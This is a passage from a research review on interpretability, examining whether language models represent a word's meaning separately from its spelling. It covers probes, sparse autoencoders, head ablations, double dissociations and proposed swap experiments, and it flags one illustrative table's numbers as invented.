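This finding partly agrees with the two-pathway account, because separate heads carry an abstract and a more format-bound version of the same information. But that information is the instruction about what to do with a word, so the finding leaves open how the model represents the word itself. It also doesn't contradict the transplants between languages, where concept induction heads did change the answer. It does mean that we can't infer that the model relies on a head just because the head is insensitive to form.

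### Concept directions that affect the answer

While *Causality ≠ Invariance* examined single heads, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the whole hidden state in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* and found abstract structure that does affect the answer. Their main task is a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and must answer "moon". A concept here is an object, which is much closer to a word's meaning than a relation such as antonymy is. With 24 examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly the right word 88% of the time.

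Xu and colleagues collected the states at the last token for many descriptions of objects and looked for directions along which the objects keep the same arrangement from the middle layers to the late ones. They then corrupted the description in a prompt and restored only the part of the state along these directions, taking it from the intact run. Restoring this part around layer 42 of 80 recovered 98% of the lost log-probability of the right word. At layer 78 it still recovered 82%, and after that the effect dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to a shift from abstract processing to producing the word's surface form.

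Removing the directions at the most affected layers lowered the right word's log-probability by more than 1, which makes the word less than 37% as likely as before. Performance did not collapse, so the model probably has other ways to reach the answer. Keeping only these directions left performance almost unchanged, except in the last layers.

The same number of random directions had much smaller effects. However, the method favours directions along which states vary a lot, and replacing those usually changes more than replacing random ones, so other high-variance directions would be a fairer control. Each description in the task also leads to one English word, so the restored part of the state could contain the idea of the moon, the token "moon" that the model is about to write, or both. The experiment is good evidence that later layers use these directions, but it can't separate meaning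 from spelling unless the same description also has to lead to words in other languages.

### Shared directions across prose, code and mathematics

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, varied the surface form much more. They took 18 patterns of reasoning, such as finding a greatest common divisor, or concluding that the ground is wet from "it is raining" and "rain makes the ground wet". They wrote three examples of each pattern in each of six forms (English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured data), 324 texts in total. They recorded the hidden states at the last token of each text in five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

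In a similarity analysis, the similarity between two states correlated most strongly with whether they shared a form. The rank correlation was 0.43–0.53, compared with only 0.10–0.20 for sharing a reasoning pattern, even at the best layers.

To find directions for the patterns, Yuan and Su averaged the states for each pattern over all forms and examples, then took the ten directions along which the 18 averages differ most. Every average contains the same mixture of forms, so if each state is the sum of a part for the pattern and a part for the form, the averages can differ only because of the patterns. They also averaged the states for each form, which gave them five form directions.

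Keeping only the ten pattern directions raised the correlation with sharing a pattern to 0.32–0.37 and lowered the correlation with sharing a form to 0.12 in GPT-2 XL and to 0.06 or less in the other models. Keeping only the form directions had the opposite effect, with correlations of about 0.63 for form and about zero for pattern.

Averaging did not guarantee that the directions for forms and patterns would overlap so little, because forms could have differed partly along the same directions as patterns. The result therefore supports the idea that models represent what a text expresses separately from how it is written. The support is weaker than it looks, though, because small sets of unrelated directions barely overlap in such a large space. The two kinds of information don't interfere much, but that could be true even if training didn't push them apart.

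Some of the shared structure may also come from shared tokens. For one logical rule, modus ponens, the Python function is named after the rule, and the mathematical and structured versions both use the letters P and Q. Overfitting to the 18 patterns is less of a concern, because directions from nine patterns still grouped examples of the other nine, with correlations of 0.28–0.33 in the three models for which the paper lists results.

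### What patching those directions shows

Yuan and Su next tested whether the models use the ten directions. They ran the same pattern in two forms and moved only part of the state from the source text to the target text:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + B^\top B\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

The rows of $B$ are the directions to replace. The researchers then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same:

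| What they replaced | Share of top ten tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | About 99% |
| Ten pattern directions | 90–96% |
| Ten directions with the most variation | 60–74% |
| The whole state | 44–56% |

They interpret the second row as evidence that the directions carry reasoning that works in any form. But both texts express the same pattern, so their states should already have similar values along these directions. Swapping those values changes little whether or not the model uses them, and random directions preserve even more. A more informative test would insert values from a different pattern and check whether the model's continuation follows that pattern.

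In all five models, the reported share for the pattern directions lies above its 95% confidence interval. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the share is 0.904 and the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.89. The share and the interval may come from different layers or prompts.

Deleting directions is a better test of whether a model uses them. The researchers used the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure how much deletion changed each model's predicted probabilities. The divergence was 0.05–0.43 after they deleted the ten pattern directions and 0.70–2.02 after they deleted the five form directions. Predictions therefore depend somewhat on the pattern and much more on the form, as we would expect at the end of a text, where the next token has to suit the language or notation.

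When the researchers replaced the whole state, the effect varied greatly between forms. Going from English to mathematical notation preserved 65–73% of the top tokens, compared with 27–50% from English to Chinese and 16–22% from English to Python. Yuan and Su conclude that models treat describing a piece of reasoning differently from carrying it out step by step. But the measure only counts next tokens, so part of the gap may reflect what usually follows each kind of text. This could explain the otherwise surprising result that English has more in common with mathematics than with Chinese prose.

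### Why sparse autoencoders learn token features

A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state $a$ as

$$\hat a = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2$ while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents. The procedure needs no labels and makes no assumption about copying, so it might seem a neutral way to find out whether a model has separate features for spelling and meaning.

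However, squared error favors features that occur often and add long vectors. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature. One candidate represents a token that fills 1% of positions and adds a vector of length 3 to the state, so including it reduces the average squared error by $0.01 \times 3^2 = 0.09$. Another represents a meaning that occurs at 0.1% of positions and adds a vector of length 1, so including it reduces the error by only 0.001. The token feature reduces the training error 90 times as much, even if the meaning matters more for what the model does next.

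*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) found both of these conditions in GPT-2 small. Some short token sequences are more than a million times as common as others in web text. The state at a position also depends mostly on nearby tokens. Given only the last three tokens, the model generally computed a state close to the one it computed from the full text. In a widely used set of autoencoders for this model, the paper estimated that 35–45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens. For common pairs, the estimate was almost 70%.

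### A lookup table for tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm's solution is to give each token $t$ its own vector in a lookup table:

$$\hat a = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Each vector starts out close to the state that the model computes for the token without any context, and training then adjusts it. The dictionary no longer needs features for the token, so its features can represent what the context adds.

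In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the new autoencoders reconstructed states as well as ordinary ones did with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of the new autoencoders' features responded strongly to any single token. The table also helped in Pythia-1.4B. Replacing the states in layer 12 with reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6% without a table and by 4.5% with one. In layer 20 of 24, the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each of several autoencoders without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. On a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one design, but they consider this result preliminary because the sample is small.

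These results show that the current token accounts for a large part of the state even in deep layers. That fits the evidence from token probes and means that a copying head has token information to read there. But the table separates what a token contributes by itself from what the context contributes, and this is not the same as separating spelling from meaning. A model can tell from "boat" alone that it is a vehicle, so the lookup vector for "boat" can contain both the spelling and the usual meaning. The lookup vector for "inals" can't supply either the bird or the clergy meaning of "cardinals", so the dictionary has to represent the one that fits the context.

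### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

The preference for tokens can mislead researchers looking for features that represent something more abstract. Many have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing text that works through a problem with ordinary text. Features that are much more active on the problem-solving text may respond to reasoning, or to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such features in six models and 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

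For each combination, they took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from other text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate a feature (for instance, three single tokens or one three-token sequence) into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, some only slightly. In the seven main combinations of model and layer, each tested on two datasets, 23–66% of features had a large increase.

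The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. A language model guessed what each feature detects, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the features passed. A feature that usually tracks reasoning could still fail this test, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and could stop after three of each kind.

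Ma and colleagues offer a simple mathematical explanation of why sparsity favours cue words. They write a state during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector spread over many other directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. Even if the dictionary has a feature for every direction, a common sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that.

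Let $a = b = 1$, so that the cue and the rest start out equally large, let $g$ cover 100 directions, and let $\lambda = 0.4$. The autoencoder reduces the cue's coefficient from 1 to 0.8, which preserves 64% of its squared length. The other coefficients are typically around 0.1, so most are below the threshold of 0.2, and only about 1.2% of their total squared length remains.

The results from Ma and colleagues show that a dictionary full of token features is poor evidence about how much of a hidden state is token-level. They don't show that language models lack abstract representations, because the model of the state is deliberately simple and the experiments concern single features. As Ma and colleagues point out, information about reasoning may be spread over many features or mixed with cues.

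### Features that last longer than one token

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, changed the autoencoder's training so that representing individual tokens would be less useful. They divided documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and averaged the hidden states in each chunk. If the contributions of individual tokens vary independently, averaging over 64 tokens shrinks them to an eighth of their size, while anything that stays constant through the chunk keeps its full size. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs this average. Another, Cross-Chunk, uses one chunk to predict the average state of a neighbouring chunk. The two chunks usually differ in wording, so features for their shared subject are more useful than features for particular tokens. A third version combines both goals.

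The researchers trained all versions on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with the same text and dictionary size as two token-level autoencoders. They then sampled 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. A feature counted as meaningful if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared an idea and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain the activation. Of the sampled features, 17.2% were meaningful in the ordinary token-level dictionary, compared with 34.8% in the Mean-Chunk dictionary.

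The researchers also tested whether the features depended on cue words. A passage can describe backtracking without a word like "wait", for example when someone finds a road closed and tries another. When the researchers removed such cues from passages about backtracking, the chosen Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of them, while the features from both token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. On the original passages, with the cue words, one of the token-level autoencoders did best across the kinds of reasoning they tested.

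All these autoencoders read hidden states from the same layer of the same model. The states must therefore have contained the information that revealed backtracking without cue words, but the token-level dictionaries failed to isolate it in one feature. So the share of features that look token-level or concept-level depends heavily on how researchers train the autoencoder. The Mean-Chunk feature also wasn't tested with a search for counterexamples, so it doesn't contradict the results of Ma and colleagues.

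When the two halves of a passage shared few words, Cross-Chunk placed the correct other half among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level method. That method, from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), divides the features into two groups. An extra training term encourages the first group to stay similar between neighbouring tokens and to differ between unrelated texts. The second group has no such constraint and represents what the first leaves over. Its features turn out to carry information about syntax.

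These two groups resemble a division between meaning and form, but the training method creates them, so their existence can't show that the language model has two pathways. They also divide information by how quickly it changes. In "She rowed the boat across the lake", the topic stays the same from word to word, while the meaning and spelling of "boat" both belong to a single word. Sorting by speed would therefore tend to group the meaning of "boat" with its spelling. A chunk average has a similar bias towards the topic of a passage and against the meaning of any single word in it.

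*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns how long each feature should remain active instead of fixing two groups in advance. Features can last for a single token or carry context over long stretches. With the same number of active features per token, this method reconstructed hidden states as well as standard autoencoders did, so a graded description fits the states about as well as one that treats every token separately. Some of the evidence from attention heads also looks graded, because concept vectors retain part of the format and the two rankings of heads overlap more than expected by chance.

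## What would show that the separation is real

The claim that a language model separates meaning from spelling can mean at least four things, each of which takes more evidence to establish than the one before:

1. Hidden states contain both kinds of information. To test this, researchers train a probe for each kind and try it on new words. The claim fails if the probes do no better than controls that can only memorize.
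2. The two kinds lie in different directions. The test is to remove the directions that carry one kind and see whether the other remains. The claim fails if removing spelling always removes a similar amount of meaning.
3. Different components carry them. Researchers can test this by removing attention heads. The claim fails if every group of heads that matters for translation matters just as much for exact copying.
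4. They travel along separate pathways that the model uses on ordinary text. Researchers would have to follow each kind from a word to a later prediction, and change one without changing the other. The claim fails if changes to one keep affecting the other, or if the pathways matter only on artificial prompts.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail the next. If spelling and meaning occupied perpendicular directions but every head copied both, they would be separate only in the geometry. A component can also represent something without affecting the model's answer, like most of the format-independent heads that Opiełka and colleagues found.

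### What a probe has to beat

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label test, which Li and Subramani's lexeme probes failed. If a probe learns random labels nearly as well as real ones, memorization could explain most of its success.

Testing on new words rules out memorization, but a probe could still use spelling as a clue to meaning, since most words that end in "berry" are fruits. A stricter test keeps the word the same and varies its sense. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Reif, Yuan and colleagues gave each word the sense whose average hidden state was nearest to the word's own. This scored 71.1 on a standard benchmark, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense. BERT's states therefore contain some information about meaning that the word's spelling doesn't determine.

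As another control, Gong and colleagues shuffled their concept vectors so that each one stood for the wrong concept. This tests whether a match depends on pairing each concept with its own vector.

None of these controls shows that the model uses what a probe finds. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite earlier work in which hidden states contained the correct answer to a question the model got wrong.

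### Angles and erasure

Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. Under the usual rule, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. Under the rule

$$\langle x, y\rangle = x_1y_1 - x_1y_2 - x_2y_1 + 2x_2y_2$$

their product is zero, so they are perpendicular. Some inner product does this for any two directions that don't lie on the same line. Researchers who claim that meaning and spelling are perpendicular must therefore justify their inner product independently of the result.

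*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) takes its inner product, and the justification for it, from work by Park and colleagues. It calls two concepts causally separable if changing one doesn't affect the distribution of the other. Under a suitable inner product, such concepts correspond to nearly perpendicular directions. The output language and a word's meaning could be separable in this sense, but a word's exact spelling and its meaning can't be, because changing "boat" to "coat" changes both.

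Perpendicularity also needs a baseline, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the OV matrices of several heads that attend to the previous token with random matrices, giving more weight to directions along which the model's activations vary. The subspaces the heads read from were about as similar as random ones, or slightly less similar, which the paper treats as only weak evidence that the heads read different things. The same comparison would work for the concept lens and the token lens, after removing the heads that appear in both.

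Concept erasure tests more directly whether one kind of information can exist without the other. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear probe can't do better than a constant guess about a property $z$ exactly when the average state is the same for every value of the property:

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid z = c] = \mathbb{E}[x] \quad \text{for every } c$$

Their method makes the smallest change to the states that achieves this. It removes at most one fewer direction than the number of values the erased property can take, so erasing the difference between capitals and lower case takes one direction and erasing the first letter takes up to 25. Erasing the token's whole identity isn't feasible in Llama-2-7b, because with about 32,000 tokens and only 4,096 dimensions, the method would probably have to delete the entire state.

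Feucht and colleagues suspect that irrelevant information interferes with word arithmetic on raw hidden states. Erasing first-letter information from those states would help test this. If first letters cause much of the interference, accuracy on capitals should rise from 47% towards the 80% achieved with the concept lens. If accuracy barely changes, first letters were not the main problem.

Such a test needs a comparison with other directions. Removing 25 random directions out of 4,096 removes on average only 0.6% of a vector's squared length, so almost any meaningful set of directions will have a larger effect. A fairer control removes 25 other directions along which the states vary as much as they do along the tested ones. The rank analysis of the lenses still lacks a comparison between 256 strong directions and 256 random ones, which would need the same care. Even successful erasure only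 prevents linear readout, so an MLP might still recover the first letter.

### What a double dissociation proves

The main evidence that some attention heads carry meaning and others carry spelling is the double dissociation between translation and nonsense copying in Llama-2-7b. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. If an injury to the temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination but not touch, vision may be more fragile than touch. An injury elsewhere that impairs touch but not vision rules out this explanation.

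Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, defends the use of double dissociations but rejects Teuber's claim that they are conclusive proof of specialization. He argues that patterns of deficits, like all other scientific data, do not logically imply a theory of how the mind works. Separate modules can still be the best explanation of a double dissociation, depending on the alternatives.

Alternatively, both tasks might draw on a single resource in different ways. Suppose a lightly damaged system gets 80% on translation and 60% on copying, while a heavily damaged one gets 20% and 40%. The first does better on translation than on copying and the second does the reverse, but the first is ahead on both tasks. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that a single resource can produce this pattern if translation depends on it more steeply than copying does. But if more of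 the resource never hurts, it can't make each system beat the other on one task. Llama-2-7b shows this stronger pattern, so a difference in difficulty between the tasks isn't enough to explain it.

Opposite impairments can also arise in a neural network without separate modules. Researchers had described a patient who read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and another who read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, reproduced this contrast by damaging a network that pronounces words by way of their meaning. Damage to the connections from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to connections within the part for meaning mainly impaired concrete words. But random damage to either set could impair either kind of word more.

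Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the experiment with a simpler design. Fifty-one units for letters connect directly to 113 units for features of meaning, which also connect to each other. The researchers trained ten such networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed 10–80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. When they damaged the connections among the meaning units, only concrete words were disproportionately impaired. The two sets of connections had therefore partly specialised, even in this simple network.

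These results are a reason not to rely on individual cases. Among 100 random lesions of the same connections, a few will differ from the rest by chance, and two that differ in opposite directions make a double dissociation. Feucht and colleagues did not choose their ablations from many random ones, but they have only one ranked group of heads for each kind of copying. They could ablate many random halves of each group. If nearly every half of the concept group damaged translation more than copying, and nearly every half of the token group did the opposite, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

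Bullinaria defends a version of the original inference. He and Nick Chater concluded in 1995 that fully distributed networks produce only single dissociations, as long as they are large enough that no single neuron acts as a module. He considers Plaut's result compatible with this and thinks the disagreement is largely about terminology. But he describes an exception in which damage spread over a whole distributed network produces a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones.

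The exception is relevant because translation relies on frequent but arbitrary word pairs, while nonsense copying applies one regular rule to sequences the model has never seen. The comparison is loose, since removing selected heads isn't the same as damaging the whole network. But it would be easy to check whether the dissociation remains when the words to translate are rare and the tokens to copy form common phrases.

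John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988 that a double dissociation doesn't generally imply separate modules. They returned to the question in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (Dunn and Kirsner, 2003). Kadlec and van Rooij replied, building on a stronger pattern from the 1988 work, the reversed association, in which performance on two tasks changes in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. They accept this pattern as enough to infer at least two underlying processes.

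In Llama-2-7b, performance on translation and nonsense copying changes in opposite directions between the two ablations. If performance on both tasks fell when the researchers removed the two groups of heads together, the results would form a reversed association. This would show only that more than one process is involved, and those processes could still share many heads and directions.

Lesions can also mislead when a system really is modular. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal which modules such a system has. Chater concludes that researchers should judge each case on its merits, together with other evidence.

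Different kinds of damage can also produce different deficits in a single network, so such deficits don't by themselves show two separate mechanisms. Lupyan's *Commentary on Thomas* describes a single network that forms the past tense of verbs. It does worse on irregular verbs after losing connections, and worse on regular verbs when the sound of their endings is degraded in its input. Feucht and colleagues avoid this problem because they apply the same kind of ablation to both groups of heads.

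### Controls for removing heads

Some assumptions that are doubtful for brain-injured patients hold for language models. Neuropsychologists have to assume that different people had the same mental architecture before their injuries, whereas researchers can damage two exact copies of one model. Neuropsychologists also have to assume that the brain doesn't reorganize itself on a large scale after an injury. This assumption holds for a model because its weights don't change during an ablation experiment.

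Ablating some of a model's attention heads also changes the activity of its other heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found backup heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when the heads that normally copy a name are ablated. A model that can still perform a task after an ablation may therefore normally rely on the ablated heads. Researchers can measure this reliance by holding all later heads at their original outputs, which prevents them from compensating.

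Accuracy can also hide how much damage an ablation does. Suppose the right translation normally leads the next-best answer by 0.5 logits, the right word in a copying task leads by 5, and an ablation reduces both leads by 1. Every translation now fails and every copy succeeds, although the damage was equal. This could explain why ablating concept induction heads hurts translation more than copying, but not why nonsense copying fails without token induction heads while translation survives. Choosing prompts with similar leads would remove the problem.

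The difference between translation and nonsense copying is largest when $k = 80$ heads are ablated, and picking the largest of many differences tends to exaggerate it. Random variation is small here, because 1,024 prompts give a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. A bigger problem is that ablating 80 heads from one group may do more damage than ablating 80 from the other. Researchers could instead choose $k$ separately for each group so that both ablations raise the prediction loss on ordinary text by the same amount.

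Replacing outputs with their averages could also cause errors. If a head outputs +1 in half of all texts and −1 in the other half, mean ablation sets its output to 0, a value it never produces. Later layers may respond unpredictably to such a value, especially when the researchers replace 80 heads at once. Inserting each head's output from another text would avoid this problem for single heads, though the combination of outputs could still be unusual.

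The most important missing control is a comparison with random heads from the same layers as the concept induction heads. Concept induction heads cluster in early-middle layers, where damage can spread through many later layers, so a comparison with random heads from the whole model would be too lenient. The researchers should also select heads with one task and test them with another. The translation test meets this condition, but the nonsense-copying test barely does.

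### When a patched subspace misleads

Researchers can look for a subspace that carries one kind of information and patch only that subspace, instead of removing whole heads. A common method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find directions where swapping the values between two prompts changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) used DAS to study questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". Negation largely preserved information about the category of the answer (a city) but changed information about which city the model preferred. Restoring selected heads and neurons to their values without negation changed this preference more than restoring matched random ones did. A similar study could search for one subspace that determines a word's meaning and another that determines its form.

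Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a search can go wrong. Suppose a state has a coordinate $u$ that differs between two words but that no later layer uses. Another coordinate, $d$, would affect the output but is always zero for both words. The source word has $(u, d) = (1, 0)$ and the target has $(-1, 0)$. Patching $u$ alone has no effect on the output, and neither does patching $d$ alone. But patching along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

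$$(-1, 0) + v\,v^\top (2, 0) = (0, 1)$$

The patch turns the difference in $u$ into a value of $d$ that neither word has, and this changes the output. The direction $v$ therefore appears to carry the word's identity to the output, although the model never uses it that way. DAS can find such a direction because it searches for any direction that changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues reported examples in GPT-2 Small.

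Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the proposed definition, and attributed the examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces. So a patch isn't necessarily misleading just because part of its direction has no effect on later layers. It would help to test the subspace on new words and check whether the patched state has values found in ordinary text. The transplants between translation prompts are less prone to this problem because Feucht and colleagues transplanted whole head outputs and didn't search for directions that gave the desired answer.

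More flexible methods make the problem worse. Causal abstraction, the general framework behind DAS, treats a network as carrying out an algorithm if a map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables makes interventions on both agree. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, nonlinear maps reached perfect agreement on language models with random weights, even though those models couldn't do the task.

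If a state identifies its whole prompt, as the injectivity results of Nikolaou and colleagues suggest, a sufficiently powerful map can decode the prompt, work out the meaning and spelling by itself, replace one of them, and encode the result as a new state. The separation would then be in the map, not the model. Researchers should therefore limit the map in advance, for example to linear maps with few directions, and run the same search on an untrained model.

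### A two-way swap

Swapping each kind of information separately would test both halves of the separation. Suppose a model has to repeat a word from earlier in its prompt, and the word is "boat" in one prompt and "CAT" in another. Researchers divide the model's state at the word's last token into a concept part and a token part, then replace one part in the "boat" prompt with its counterpart from the "CAT" prompt. Ideally, replacing only the concept part would make the model output "cat", and replacing only the token part would make it output "BOAT".

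Capitalization is the measure of form because it doesn't depend on which word is used. If the token part also contained the letters of "CAT", inserting it would automatically change the meaning. A trial counts as a change only if the answer takes on the source word's meaning or form, so nonsensical answers don't count.

Suppose the experiment gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| Part swapped | Meaning changes | Form changes |
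|---|---|---|
| Concept part | 70% | 5% |
| Token part | 30% | 65% |

The concept part carries meaning and has little effect on form. The token part mainly carries form, but swapping it also changes the meaning fairly often. These results would support a representation of meaning that is largely independent of form, but not an equally independent representation of form.

The percentages alone don't show how often a swap changed only what it was meant to change. For the concept part, the meaning changed without the form in 65–70% of trials. For the token part, the form changed without the meaning in 35–65% of trials, depending on how often both changed together. If the meaning changed only when the form did, the model wrote "CAT" in the trials where the meaning changed, and the swap moved the whole word. If the two never changed together, the model wrote "cat" in those trials, which would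 suggest that the token part mistakenly contains meaning. Researchers should therefore report all four combinations of whether the form changed and whether the meaning changed.

Overlap between the two parts doesn't easily explain the asymmetry. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derived a bound on how much a change to one feature disturbs the output through other features. The part that depends on the intervention is proportional to

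$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} \langle f_k, f_j \rangle^2$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the change to feature $j$ and each $f$ is a feature's direction with length 1. The inner product of two directions is the same in either order. If one direction stood for meaning and one for form, equal changes along them would therefore interfere with each other equally. Effects of 5% and 30% require some further difference, such as a larger change in the token part or a meaning that is easier to change than the form.

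The asymmetry could also reflect the order of computation. A model works out meaning from tokens, so changing the token part in an early layer may change the meaning that later layers compute. Repeating the swap at each layer would test this. If the order of computation is responsible, the 30% should shrink when the swap happens after the model has formed the meaning, while the effect on form remains. If the 30% persists, the token part itself probably contains meaning.

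The experiment also needs a control swap of the same size along other directions in which the states vary about as much. If the control changed the meaning in 28% of trials, the 30% from swapping the token part would be unremarkable. The 30% of trials in which swapping the concept part didn't change the meaning also matter, because enough of the original meaning may remain elsewhere in the state or at other positions to preserve it.

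Miller and colleagues showed that training can make it easier to swap features cleanly. They inserted a sparse autoencoder into Gemma 2 2B, penalized overlap between its features, and adapted the model to it. After they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still solved the arithmetic problem it had been given. Without the penalty, the features overlapped more. The experiment shows that training can produce more separate representations, but not that ordinary models already have them.

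The transplants of concept induction heads in Llama-2-7b come close to providing the first row of the table. The transplants of function vector heads don't provide the second row, because they moved an instruction about which language to write, while the swap moves the form of a word that the model has read. To provide it, researchers would have to transplant the outputs of token induction heads between prompts that copy words in different forms.

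### From a clean swap to a pathway

A clean swap at one position would not show the route by which the model reaches its prediction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) proposes a way to compare whole routes. For each prompt, the method traces which features contribute to a probe's reading of a concept and which contribute to the next token's logit. It then removes the features that appear in only one trace. If the routes are distinct, removing the features found only in the concept trace should lower the probe's score but leave the predicted token unchanged. Removing those found only in the token trace should change the predicted token but leave the probe's score intact.

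This design separates representing a concept from generating a token, which differs from separating a word's meaning from its spelling. Representing the concept of the moon and generating "moon" as the next token can both depend on meaning. To adapt the test to meaning and spelling, researchers could trace two behaviours that use the same earlier word, such as translating it and copying it exactly, and remove the features that only one of them depends on.

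The pathways should also matter in ordinary text. Researchers could remove each group of heads and measure the prediction loss on books or news articles. They would measure it separately where the text repeats an earlier word exactly ("the boat … the boat") and where it refers to the same thing with a different word ("the boat … the vessel"). Removing token induction heads should mainly affect the exact repetitions, and removing concept induction heads should mainly affect the rewordings. If neither removal had a selective effect, the two pathways might be important only in word lists and random sequences.

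In the table, "not tried" means that no one appears to have used the method in a published test of meaning against spelling in a language model, even if researchers have used it for other properties.

| Claim | Test | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| States contain both | Sound probes beat a control with random vectors | Passed in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| States contain both | Lexeme probes beat random labels | Failed |
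| States contain both | States distinguish senses of the same word | Passed in BERT; only illustrated in Llama-2-7b |
| Different directions | The lenses' directions overlap no more than random ones | Not tried |
| Different directions | Meaning survives the erasure of spelling, and the reverse | Not tried |
| Different directions | The 256 strongest lens directions beat 256 random ones | Not tried |
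| Different components | Removing each group of heads impairs a different task | Passed in Llama-2-7b; passed with exceptions in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b; failed in Pythia-6.9b |
| Different components | The chosen heads matter more than random heads from the same layers | Not tried for translation and copying |
| Different components | The result holds with real outputs in place of averages | Not tried |
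| Separate pathways | Transplanting concept induction heads changes meaning but not language | Passed in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, less well for some languages |
| Separate pathways | Transplanting token induction heads changes form but not meaning | Not tried |
| Separate pathways | A two-way swap within one hidden state changes each separately | Not tried |
| Separate pathways | Each ablation has a selective effect on ordinary text | Not tried |
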